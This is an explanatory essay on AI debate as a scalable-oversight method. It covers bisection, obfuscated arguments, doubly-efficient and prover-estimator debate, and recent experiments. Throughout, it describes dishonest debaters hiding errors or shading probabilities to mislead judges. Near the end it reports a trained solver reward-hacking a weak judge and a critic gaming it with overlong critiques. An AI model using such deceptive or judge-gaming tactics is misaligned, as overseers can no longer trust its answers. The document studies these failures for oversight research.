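If the referee examines the first half of the run, the cheat says it meant 44, and every step from 1 to 44 is correct. If the referee examines the second half, the cheat says it meant 59, and every step from 59 to 14 is correct. The honest party knows that no single number makes both halves correct, but it can challenge only one half.

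Barnes and colleagues describe the same trick with a machine whose state is too large for the judge to read, so the debaters must summarise it. After a few rounds, the midpoint and both ends of the interval are all summaries. A huge number of exact states may then fit each summary, so the honest debater cannot tell which half to attack.

Rollups use state hashes to prevent a party from changing its claim during a dispute, but ordinary language has no equivalent of a hash. Cross-examination is meant to have the same effect by making it risky for a debater to change what it meant, though a debater can still be evasive.

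#### Without an affordable trace

Determinism alone is not enough to keep an error from being hidden. The search for divisors is deterministic at any size, and the referee could divide by any one candidate. For the 600-digit number, narrowing the run down to a single step would take only about 997 rounds.

The honest party still loses, even though it knows from the Fermat test that the program must find a divisor. If it tells the referee that the program has found one by the midpoint, it has to name the divisor, and it can't. If it answers "none" every time, it agrees with the cheat until only the final step is left, and then has to claim that the last candidate is a divisor. The referee tries that candidate, finds that it doesn't divide the number, and accepts the cheat's false result.

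The same difficulty arises with any long enough computation. A run of 2²⁰⁰ steps needs only 200 rounds of bisection, which a referee could complete in minutes. But the first question is about the state after 2¹⁹⁹ steps, and a computer executing a billion billion steps per second would need about 2.5 × 10³⁴ years to reach it. Neither party knows the answer, so neither can be honest in the sense the proof requires, which is to report what it has computed.

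A client who delegates a computation avoids this problem by asking only for programs that the servers can run. Li and colleagues point out that recursive debate lacks this protection, because finding the flawed part of an argument can take far more computation than writing the parts. The dishonest party can write down three ranges in a moment, but the honest party would need longer than the age of the universe to search them.

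How often real questions have such a large gap is an open question. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that many tasks ask for the best example of something, and an opponent with more time can usually win by finding a better one. In those tasks, a judge can give one side more computing power and see whether the answer changes. Searching for a prime factor is unusual because partial work gives almost no advantage until the factor is found. But the physics arguments did not rely on any such mathematics, and the people making them could not find the errors either.

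#### Without a reliable referee

The referee has to judge every step correctly, because the cheat can choose the step at which the search ends. In the sixteen-step example, state 7 is 48 and state 8 is 44. If the referee mistakenly believes that 48 leads to 50, a cheat who knows this can report 50 for state 8 and the true values for states 4, 6 and 7. The search then ends at the step from 7 to 8, and the referee accepts the false result of 14, although it would have judged the other fifteen steps correctly.

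A contract's designers can test it on every type of instruction and fix any errors. Human judges' weak points, such as unfamiliar concepts or phrases that most people misread, are harder to list. In the 2019 debates, the team deliberately let the dishonest debater choose the objection for the next round. A single claim that judges tended to misread could therefore decide a debate, even if they would have understood everything else.

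## What happens when the disputed step needs a human judgement?

When bisection ends at a processor instruction, a contract can execute it. A debate about a scientific question may end at a step that only a person can judge, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, adapt the dispute procedure so that people judge such steps. They call the method *doubly-efficient debate* because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computing power.

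The theorem in the 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must be able to win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

Such protocols are useful in practice because human attention is scarce. Suppose a developer wants to train a language model to draft contracts. A lawyer would have to read every draft in full to judge it, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Legislators passed them without noticing a few key phrases that gave him enormous power.

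### A program that consults people

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the task as a program with T steps. Most steps follow fixed rules, but at any step the program may ask a yes-or-no question of an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. The oracle represents human judgement and any other outside information, such as a sensor reading.

For example, suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses. The program consults the oracle on whether a lawyer would accept each clause, and outputs "yes" if every answer is yes. Running it with real lawyers takes 1,000 judgements.

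The debaters predict lawyers' answers from what they learned in training instead of asking real lawyers, and they may lie about their predictions. Only the judge asks people questions, so only the judge's questions count towards the human effort required. After training, the debaters still debate each new question, but nobody consults a person. The user trusts the answer unless the opposing debater points out a flaw.

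### Why one prover is not enough

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover can convince a weak verifier about any problem in PSPACE. The PCP theorem shows that, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, a prover can rewrite a solution so that a verifier who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing if it is wrong. Either theorem would save a great deal of human attention, but both are false for computations that use an oracle.

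In the contract example, a single prover claims that lawyers would accept all 1,000 clauses, and the verifier asks lawyers about ten. Suppose someone swaps in one bad clause where the verifier is unlikely to check. The prover can send the same messages as before, and the verifier gets the same answers unless it asks about the bad clause. It therefore accepts the bad contract in about 99% of the cases where it would have accepted the good one. A longer conversation with the prover doesn't help, because a lawyer's opinion of one clause doesn't determine their opinion of another.

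The standard proofs for ordinary programs avoid this problem by encoding the program's rules as polynomials, so that a single error shows up almost everywhere. Nobody can encode a lawyer's judgement this way without knowing how the lawyer reaches it.

With a second debater, the judge needs only one human judgement. Bob predicts that lawyers would reject clause 612 and points to it, and the judge asks a lawyer about that clause alone. Bisection likewise works with an oracle because the referee needs to know what a step returns but not how it works. Either a person or a processor can therefore supply the answer.

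### Two protocols for settled judgements

The two simpler protocols assume that a question always gets the same answer, whoever the judge asks. Alice argues that the program outputs "yes", and Bob argues that it outputs "no".

The *midpoint protocol* is the search from the 2018 proposal, in which Alice states midpoints and Bob picks the half that contains a false step. The only addition is that the judge asks a person when the last step needs a human judgement.

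An honest Alice runs the program once. An honest Bob runs it from the states Alice claims, to see which half goes wrong, and this takes about 2T steps in total. Because the protocol uses no hashes, the judge has to read each midpoint state in full. That could be a lot of reading for a person, since the state of a literature review might include notes on every study so far. (As printed, the rules send the debate into the half that Bob called correct. Swapping the two cases fixes this.)

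The other protocol needs no search. Alice writes out the whole trace, and Bob points to one step that she got wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step uses. The judge reads those few entries and checks the step. Bob can find the wrong step by running the program himself, with his own predictions of what people would say, and comparing the two traces. If he points to a correct step, he loses.

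Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify this as debate with cross-examination, because the judge can read selected parts of the exchange and anyone can question separate copies of the debaters. The amount of work the judge does depends on the length of one question, regardless of how much the program holds in memory.

### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as a judge who asks a randomly chosen person. If 75% of people think a study is flawed, the answer is "yes" with probability 0.75. The program's output is then random too, and the debate is about whether it outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds or at most one third.

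Bisection needs each state to have only one next state, so the third protocol makes both debaters use the same draw. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 0.75.
2. Each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, without seeing the other's. Suppose they pick 0.62 and 0.81.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which gives 0.43.
4. Because 0.43 is no greater than 0.75, the answer at this step is "yes", and the program continues from there.
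5. If Bob thinks that Alice broke the rules or misstated the probability, he can stop the debate.

If either debater picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other does, so neither can steer the program towards a convenient answer. Each debater gets the other's number by questioning a separate copy of it, so neither side can adjust its number to fit the other's.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people the question at that step and compares Alice's probability with the share who say yes. Bob wins if the difference reaches a fixed margin, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the program's last answer decides it.

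The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. A single debate can't guarantee much more, because the program itself may give the right output only two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the guarantee to around 99%.

The table lists the resources each protocol needs. T is the number of steps, S the size of the program's memory, and *l* the length of a question to a person. K, a measure of how sensitive the program is to small errors, matters only in the third protocol.

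| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice states midpoints | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | At most one |
| Alice writes the whole trace | O(T log T) | O(*l* log T) | At most one |
| Answers vary between people | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + *l* log T) | O(K²) |

### Small errors add up

A dishonest Alice can misstate every probability by an amount too small to notice instead of making one large false claim, as a cheat can with rounding errors.

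Suppose the program now asks whether a lawyer would object to each of the 1,000 clauses, and outputs "yes" if there is an objection to any of them. Suppose also that no lawyer would object to any clause, so the program should never output "yes". If Alice puts the probability of an objection at 0.001 for every clause, the program outputs "yes" with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, even though each of her estimates is off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

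How much damage such errors do depends on what the program does with the answers.

| What the program outputs | True chance of "yes" | Chance with every probability 0.001 too high | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer about one clause picked at random | 0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| "Yes" if there is at least one objection | 0% | 63% | 1,000 |
| "Yes" if the number of objections is odd | 0% | 43% | 1,000 |

If no probability is off by more than some amount, the chance that the program outputs "yes" changes by at most K times that amount, where K is the program's *Lipschitz constant*. For a program with T steps, K is never much larger than T.

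Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024, conference version) note that small errors in a survey barely affect the average answer, but one wrong answer changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. They argue that computing such a fragile quantity from human answers makes little sense anyway, since any real survey contains small errors. This is a fair defence for the odd-or-even question, but a weaker one for the program that looks for a single objection, because people have good reason to ask whether a contract contains even one bad clause.

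A larger K requires a smaller margin, and detecting an error half as large takes four times as many people, so the number of judgements grows with K². The protocol saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Ideally, K stays the same however long the program runs.

### Twenty million judgements

For a program whose K doesn't grow, the number of human judgements is constant, meaning that it doesn't depend on the program's length. The constant is very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K, rounded up, and have the judge collect

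r = 192 d² log 100

judgements on the step where Bob stopped. The logarithm is natural, since the probabilities in the proof do not work out with any other base. For K = 1, d is 150, and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge needs so many people because the margin is only 1/(4d), or 1/600. If Alice says 75%, she loses unless the share of people who say yes falls between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

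A program that consults people fewer than 20 million times would therefore take less human effort to run directly with real people, at least for a single run. For the contract programs with K = 1,000, the formula gives about 20 trillion judgements. Repeating the debate whenever Bob stops it multiplies these figures again.

The honest debater also has to do a lot of computation. In the proof, it estimates each probability by sampling its own simulation of human judgement, which takes about 50 million samples per step for a program of 1,000 steps with K = 1. A model that could output an accurate probability directly would not need these samples.

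These numbers come from a proof meant to establish a rate of growth, and its constants are loose. The proof limits sampling error with a weak version of a standard inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, also standard, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million samples, a sixth as many. That is still far too many, and no choice of inequality would help much while the margin stays at a sixth of a percentage point.

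Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the main theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The Lean version uses different constants, which they advise readers to trust over the paper's if in doubt, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the printed protocol. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description, the Lean proof counts only questions to the oracle as time and establishes that the honest debater wins often enough. It also defines K separately for each input, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

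In the Lean code, Alice gives a probability, Bob accepts it or calls the judge, and the protocol draws the random number, so the debaters don't have to produce one together. Irving (2023) described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step" when he announced the work in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. The Lean proof is strong evidence that the mathematics is right, but it is not evidence about whether people behave like the oracle.

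### Does caffeine help students learn?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the third protocol with a researcher who wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She writes a plan in ordinary language:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.
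3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.
4. Measure how much the studies differ and why.

The plan plays the role of the program. Fixed rules can settle most of its steps, such as whether a trial lasted six weeks, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement. Alice carries out the plan and quotes the passages that justify each decision, while Bob checks her work as she goes.

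Suppose Alice claims there is a 3/4 probability that a person would call a particular study clearly flawed. If Bob accepts this, the jointly drawn number decides whether the review excludes the study, so another run of the same debate might include it. If Bob thinks the study is sound, he stops the debate and the judge asks people whether it is clearly flawed. Nobody has to read the other studies. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

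The example leaves open how accurate the estimate must be. A researcher might survey 400 people, but the result would be accurate only to about four percentage points either way, and the proof allows an error of only a sixth of a point even if K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't estimate K for this plan. K would be small if the conclusion hardly changed when readers became slightly stricter about every study at once, and larger if many studies were borderline and excluding them pushed the result in the same direction.

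In an extension of the protocol, Alice, rather than the researcher, proposes the plan and justifies it step by step. The program first checks that each step of the justification is clearly correct, then carries out the plan. Bob can object to the plan as well as to its execution, and the judge's workload stays the same. This covers the more useful case, in which a person asks a question without knowing how to answer it.

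### How much must the judge read?

The 2023 protocols limit how many questions the judge puts to people. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define a problem's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of the debate and its input that the judge has to read.

The method again has one debater write everything down and the other point to an error. Suppose a circuit of simple gates, each combining two bits into one, computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, then three bits of Alice's record: the gate's two inputs and its output. For a circuit of a trillion gates, Bob's number takes 40 bits, so the judge reads a total of 43.

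The same trick shortens other debates. If a judge would have to read a whole transcript and do a long calculation to reach a verdict, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, for an input of length n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. That class extends PSPACE by giving the solver a short hint that depends only on the input's length.

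The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each based on what it has read so far, has fewer than 2^q places it could look. If the answer can depend on any bit of the input, the judge must be able to look at any of them. It must therefore read at least 20 bits for an input of a million bits, and choosing places at random would reduce this by at most about three bits.

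The paper's conclusion gives "around 20 queries" as the requirement for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But 20 is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and is 23 queries for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. Showing that a particular problem needs more than 20 may be very hard. A proof that some efficiently solvable problem needs log n + 6 queries, or 26 here, would show that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best such result so far for an explicit problem is about 5n.

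Reading a bit is also much less work than making a human judgement. Twenty bits are less than three letters of text, and a person deciding whether a study is flawed must read about the study. The 2026 model has no oracle for human judgement, and its debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists both points among its open problems, along with whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts. The result supports the idea that a judge can find the disputed place with little reading, but it doesn't reduce the 20 million judgements the judge may need to make there.

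### What the debaters must know

All three protocols assume that both debaters can predict human judgement on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. They would not be enough in the third protocol. With K = 1, an honest Alice who predicts that 75% of people will see a flaw loses if the true figure is 76% and Bob stops the debate at that step. A dishonest Bob needs to find only one such step in the program. A wider margin of error would protect an honest Alice, but it would also let a dishonest Alice misstate her probabilities by more.

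Even with perfect predictions, the debaters only know what people would say. Suppose a study has a serious statistical flaw that one reader in ten would notice. An honest Alice gives the probability as 0.1, the judge's survey matches, and the flawed study probably stays in the review even though the procedure worked as designed. In slides about the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this kind of bias as a problem for future research, since debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong. They also ask whether debate could tolerate an oracle that is wrong on a limited set of questions, or on a random selection. The limited set is harder to handle because a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards those questions.

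The protocols also require a written argument that people could, in principle, check at every step, and an honest debater able to produce all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that an AI system's reasoning may not break down into such steps. It replies that human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, and that by a widely held conjecture any computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. A version that people can check should therefore exist, with a length at most polynomial in that of the AI's own reasoning.

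But a polynomial can be large. If the system reaches its answer in 100,000 steps, using shortcuts it learned from an enormous body of text, and the version written for people takes the square of that number, the honest debater has to write out ten billion steps. That may be far more than it can produce, even though it knows the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed prover-estimator debate for arguments that a debater cannot write out in full.

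## What happens when nobody can write out and check every step?

An AI system may reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person needs to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that writes a large change to a company's software. Under doubly-efficient debate, the system must also explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. If that explanation is too long to write, the other debater has no trace to compare with its own, and bisection cannot start.

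Recursive debate needs much less writing. Alice splits her claim into ten smaller ones, Bob picks one, and she splits that one again. After six rounds she has written 60 claims, although the full argument would contain a million at the bottom level. But in an obfuscated argument, Bob doesn't know which of the ten claims is false, so he doesn't know which one to pick.

### Estimating instead of objecting

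In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob does not have that choice. Alice, the prover, splits the question into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then find fault with Bob's estimates.

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and there are ten studies of it.

1. Alice answers that the drug works.
2. Bob estimates the probability that it does. Suppose he says 30%.
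3. Alice says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right. She says it is too low.
4. She splits her answer into ten claims, each saying that one study is sound. The drug counts as effective if at least six of them are.
5. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false claims, because the studies may share a flaw. These probabilities also fix how likely each single claim is.
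6. A random draw from Bob's probabilities gives ten yes-or-no answers. If at least six are yes, Alice gains 0.7 points. Otherwise she loses 0.3.
7. Alice picks the claim on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth. The debate returns to step 3 with that claim and Bob's estimate of it.
8. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Alice's average reward in step 6 is the difference between Bob's old estimate and the one his new estimates imply. If he first gives the drug a 30% chance of working and his ratings of the studies then imply 80%, she gains 0.5. Bob can avoid this loss by keeping his estimates consistent, but if they are consistently wrong, the error will show when the person gives a verdict at the end. The stakes grow every round, so an honest Alice can recover what she lost earlier. She also gets a small reward at the start if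 an answer drawn at random from Bob's first estimate matches hers.

Now suppose Alice is the cheat and claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She splits the possible divisors into three ranges that look equally likely to contain one. Bob has run the Fermat test, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one range contains a divisor and that each has a one in three chance of being it. His estimates are consistent, and Alice knows no more than he does. Suppose she says that his figure of two thirds for "the first range is empty" is too low, and the answer is then revealed. She gains 1/3 in two cases out of three and loses 2/3 in the other, for an average of zero. She also misses the reward for agreeing with Bob at the start, so she would have done better to tell the truth.

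Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who cannot find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest Bob can misuse these rules by spreading small doubts over many true claims. The effect on the conclusion depends on how the claims combine. A split is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most ε in the probability of each part change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The number ρ resembles the Lipschitz constant K of doubly-efficient debate, but it applies to one split at a time.

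Suppose all ten claims are true, and Bob wants to keep the conclusion at 0%.

| | Conclusion needs all ten claims | Conclusion needs six of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that must be false together to overturn it | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of being false that Bob must give each claim | 10% | 50% |
| Lowest chance of the conclusion if Bob gives each claim 90% | 0% | 80% |
| ρ | 10 | 2 |
| Bob's smallest possible error after three such rounds | 0.1% | 12.5% |

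If the conclusion needs all ten claims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is then only ten percentage points off on each claim, and he can do the same with whichever claim Alice picks. If the conclusion needs only six, he has to be 50 points off on at least one claim, and Alice will pick that one. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies support a drug and the conclusion is that most of them do, which gives a ρ of 4.

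### What each side can count on

An honest Alice can win against any Bob, regardless of his computing power, if her splits are stable and she can answer every claim in them. With d levels of splitting, her average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. For three levels and ρ = 2, this lower bound is 1/16.

The guarantee for Bob doesn't require stability. For any strategy Alice plays, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 60% of the time therefore earns about 60% of what an honest one would. This gives her a reason to answer truthfully, but the guarantee covers only averages, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

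Bob may consult a copy of Alice's model, and the proof gives an upper limit on how often he needs to. For a split into q parts, the limit includes a factor of q times 2 to the power 3q, which is 128 for two parts and about 10.7 billion for ten. The drug debate above would take far too much computation if Bob needed that many consultations. The proof constructs Bob using the correct answers, which nobody has during a real debate. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

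The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors.

#### True answers that Alice cannot defend

Suppose the 600-digit number really is prime, and Alice's only argument is that none of the three ranges contains a divisor. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates the honest Bob gave for the composite number. Alice then wins very little, because her argument needs all three claims and Bob is only slightly wrong about each. This true argument and the cheat's false one look the same under the protocol, so it rejects both.

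Alice needs only one stable argument to win. To show that a number is prime, she could give a short proof instead, but other questions may have no such alternative. A mathematical proof usually depends on every line, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

Setting ρ higher would let the protocol accept more arguments. No split into ten parts has a ρ above 10, so a protocol with ρ set to 10 would accept every such split. But with three levels, honest Alice's guaranteed payoff would fall from 1/16 to 1/10,000, and the training signal would be about as weak as if Bob had picked claims at random.

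### Is obfuscation now less of a worry?

Debate researchers have argued publicly about how much this result changes. One sceptic, who worked on the 2020 debates, admired the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. The sceptic argued that a judge could always have kept false answers out by rejecting every argument that might hide an error, that the hard part was accepting honest arguments, and that the new protocol does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem.

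On this view, obfuscation could turn out to matter less for two reasons. It might be rare in practice, either because debaters find it hard to obfuscate an arbitrary claim or because most things they know have a compact, stable argument. The honest debaters of 2020 may have used poor tactics, relying on long chains when they could have offered several independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw, if there were one. Mathematicians could locate a flaw in the short proof behind a primality test, but nobody could do so if the claim were split into ranges of possible divisors.

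The reply was that the result should be significant to the many people who had feared that obfuscation would let false answers win. Current models also seem to carry over what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions, so the main practical issues may be how much debate training costs and how much reliability it adds.

Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about how many true answers have a stable argument that an AI system can find. A proposed test asks whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like.

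The two sides also broadly agree that experiments need trained judges who study each question closely and are right nearly every time. An average improvement over a baseline isn't enough, because it can be statistically significant even when the judges are still often wrong.

### Finding the first error in a written argument

Checkers are better at detecting that an argument contains an error than at finding where the error begins. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 answers that leading models had written to olympiad mathematics problems, and had experts mark all 1,860 steps. GPT-5, the best of 29 checkers, scored 89.7% at judging whether a whole solution was sound, but 70.6% at naming the first wrong step. Both scores average its accuracy on sound and flawed solutions. Checkers had scored higher on easier tests. One specialised checker scored 78.3 on ProcessBench,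 a 2024 benchmark, but 37.3 on the new problems.

The same gap appears when AI agents use tools such as search engines. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. The likely reason is that an early mistake makes later steps wrong too, and those are easier to recognise. Models can also place the error too early. On the visual puzzles of *PRISM-Bench* (2025), some models marked sound earlier steps as wrong after seeing an incorrect final answer.

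Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, tested how well four models, none of them at the frontier, could check a complete chain of reasoning in one pass. The models found the first error in 46% to 81% of flawed solutions to school mathematics problems, but in only 12% to 45% of flawed medical arguments. The model that scored 45% also rejected two thirds of the sound medical arguments.

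Checkers also did worse on longer problems. In a separate arithmetic test, a method that checks an argument piece by piece scored 99% on the shortest problems and 47% on the longest. Wang and colleagues' own method, which also compares each step with the one after it, fell from 98% to 57%. Unlike the referee in a bisection, these checkers had no rival trace to compare the argument with.

People may need reasoning presented differently than models do. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, some of it with one planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led them to mark correct reasoning as wrong more often. In *Structure Enables Effective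 Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models located their own first errors more accurately when the reasoning was structured.

This is a warning for debate, which works by dividing arguments into parts. It is a mild one, because the reasoning that Lim and colleagues showed averaged fewer than four steps, and an argument of thirty claims might well be unreadable without some structure.

### Recent debate experiments

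Experiments in 2023 and 2024 mostly found that debate helped judges who could not read the text under discussion. Results were weaker or mixed when judges could see everything. Newer experiments have tested stronger models and, in one case, trained them through debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single system argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

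A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest result, far below the 90% that the OpenAI team wanted from its judges in 2019. Accuracy on related questions rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to these questions, but their own statistical test gave no evidence that the rise was more than chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could also be chance.

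*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

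Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the condition holds generally, critiques would help less against obfuscated arguments, because a critic who cannot find the error has no specific claim for the judge to check. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate in training, as the 2018 proposal intended. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when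 training used the true answers.

The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they note that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

None of these experiments tested the long arguments in which obfuscation arises. Carro et al. and Kenton et al. deliberately kept the exchanges short, and Elasky et al. chose problems whose answers a program could check. The results are good evidence that a critic can help a judge with short, checkable disputes, but they provide little evidence about arguments with dozens of claims.

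### When a word changes its meaning

Even a short argument can mislead a judge if one of its words changes meaning. Suppose Alice argues as follows:

1. Caffeine improves students' performance.
2. Students whose performance improves get higher marks.
3. Therefore caffeine gives students higher marks.

The first claim may be true if "performance" means reaction time, and the second may be true if it means understanding of the course. Bob accepts the first claim in one sense, and Alice then relies on it in the other. A judge who checks each step separately finds nothing wrong. The debaters seem to agree on a starting point for step 2, but they agree only on its wording, not on its meaning.

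In a computation, a state hash would commit both parties to one state. Cross-examination partly does the same for the meaning of words. Bob asks a separate copy of Alice, which has seen only the first claim, what "performance" means. If it answers "reaction time", step 2 no longer follows. If it answers "understanding of the course", Bob can challenge step 1.

Prover-estimator debate has a similar rule in its last round. The judge asks Alice for the piece of evidence in dispute without showing her any of the debate. Her answer can then depend only on the original question and which piece the judge wants, so she can't adapt it to the line of attack. All the answers she would give make up one fixed body of evidence, even though nobody writes it out. A Merkle root likewise commits a party to a whole trace while the referee sees only a few entries.

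The commitment is weaker than a hash in three ways. A language model's answers can vary by chance, so two honest copies may define a word differently. Training could also teach every copy to give the same vague definition, which commits Alice to very little. And cross-examination helps only if Bob notices that a word is ambiguous and asks about it, whereas a state hash covers all of memory.

Carro and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, requiring each debater to argue from a fixed general position, for example that supersonic airliners had existed or that they had not. They expected that without this rule, two models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same view in different words. The rule fixes a debater's overall position but not the meaning of individual words.

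Ambiguity can hurt an honest debater as well. In *PRISM-Bench*, models sometimes marked a step as wrong when it was only underspecified, especially if later steps relied on it. Alice could therefore be honest but lose to a mistaken objection because she left a word undefined.
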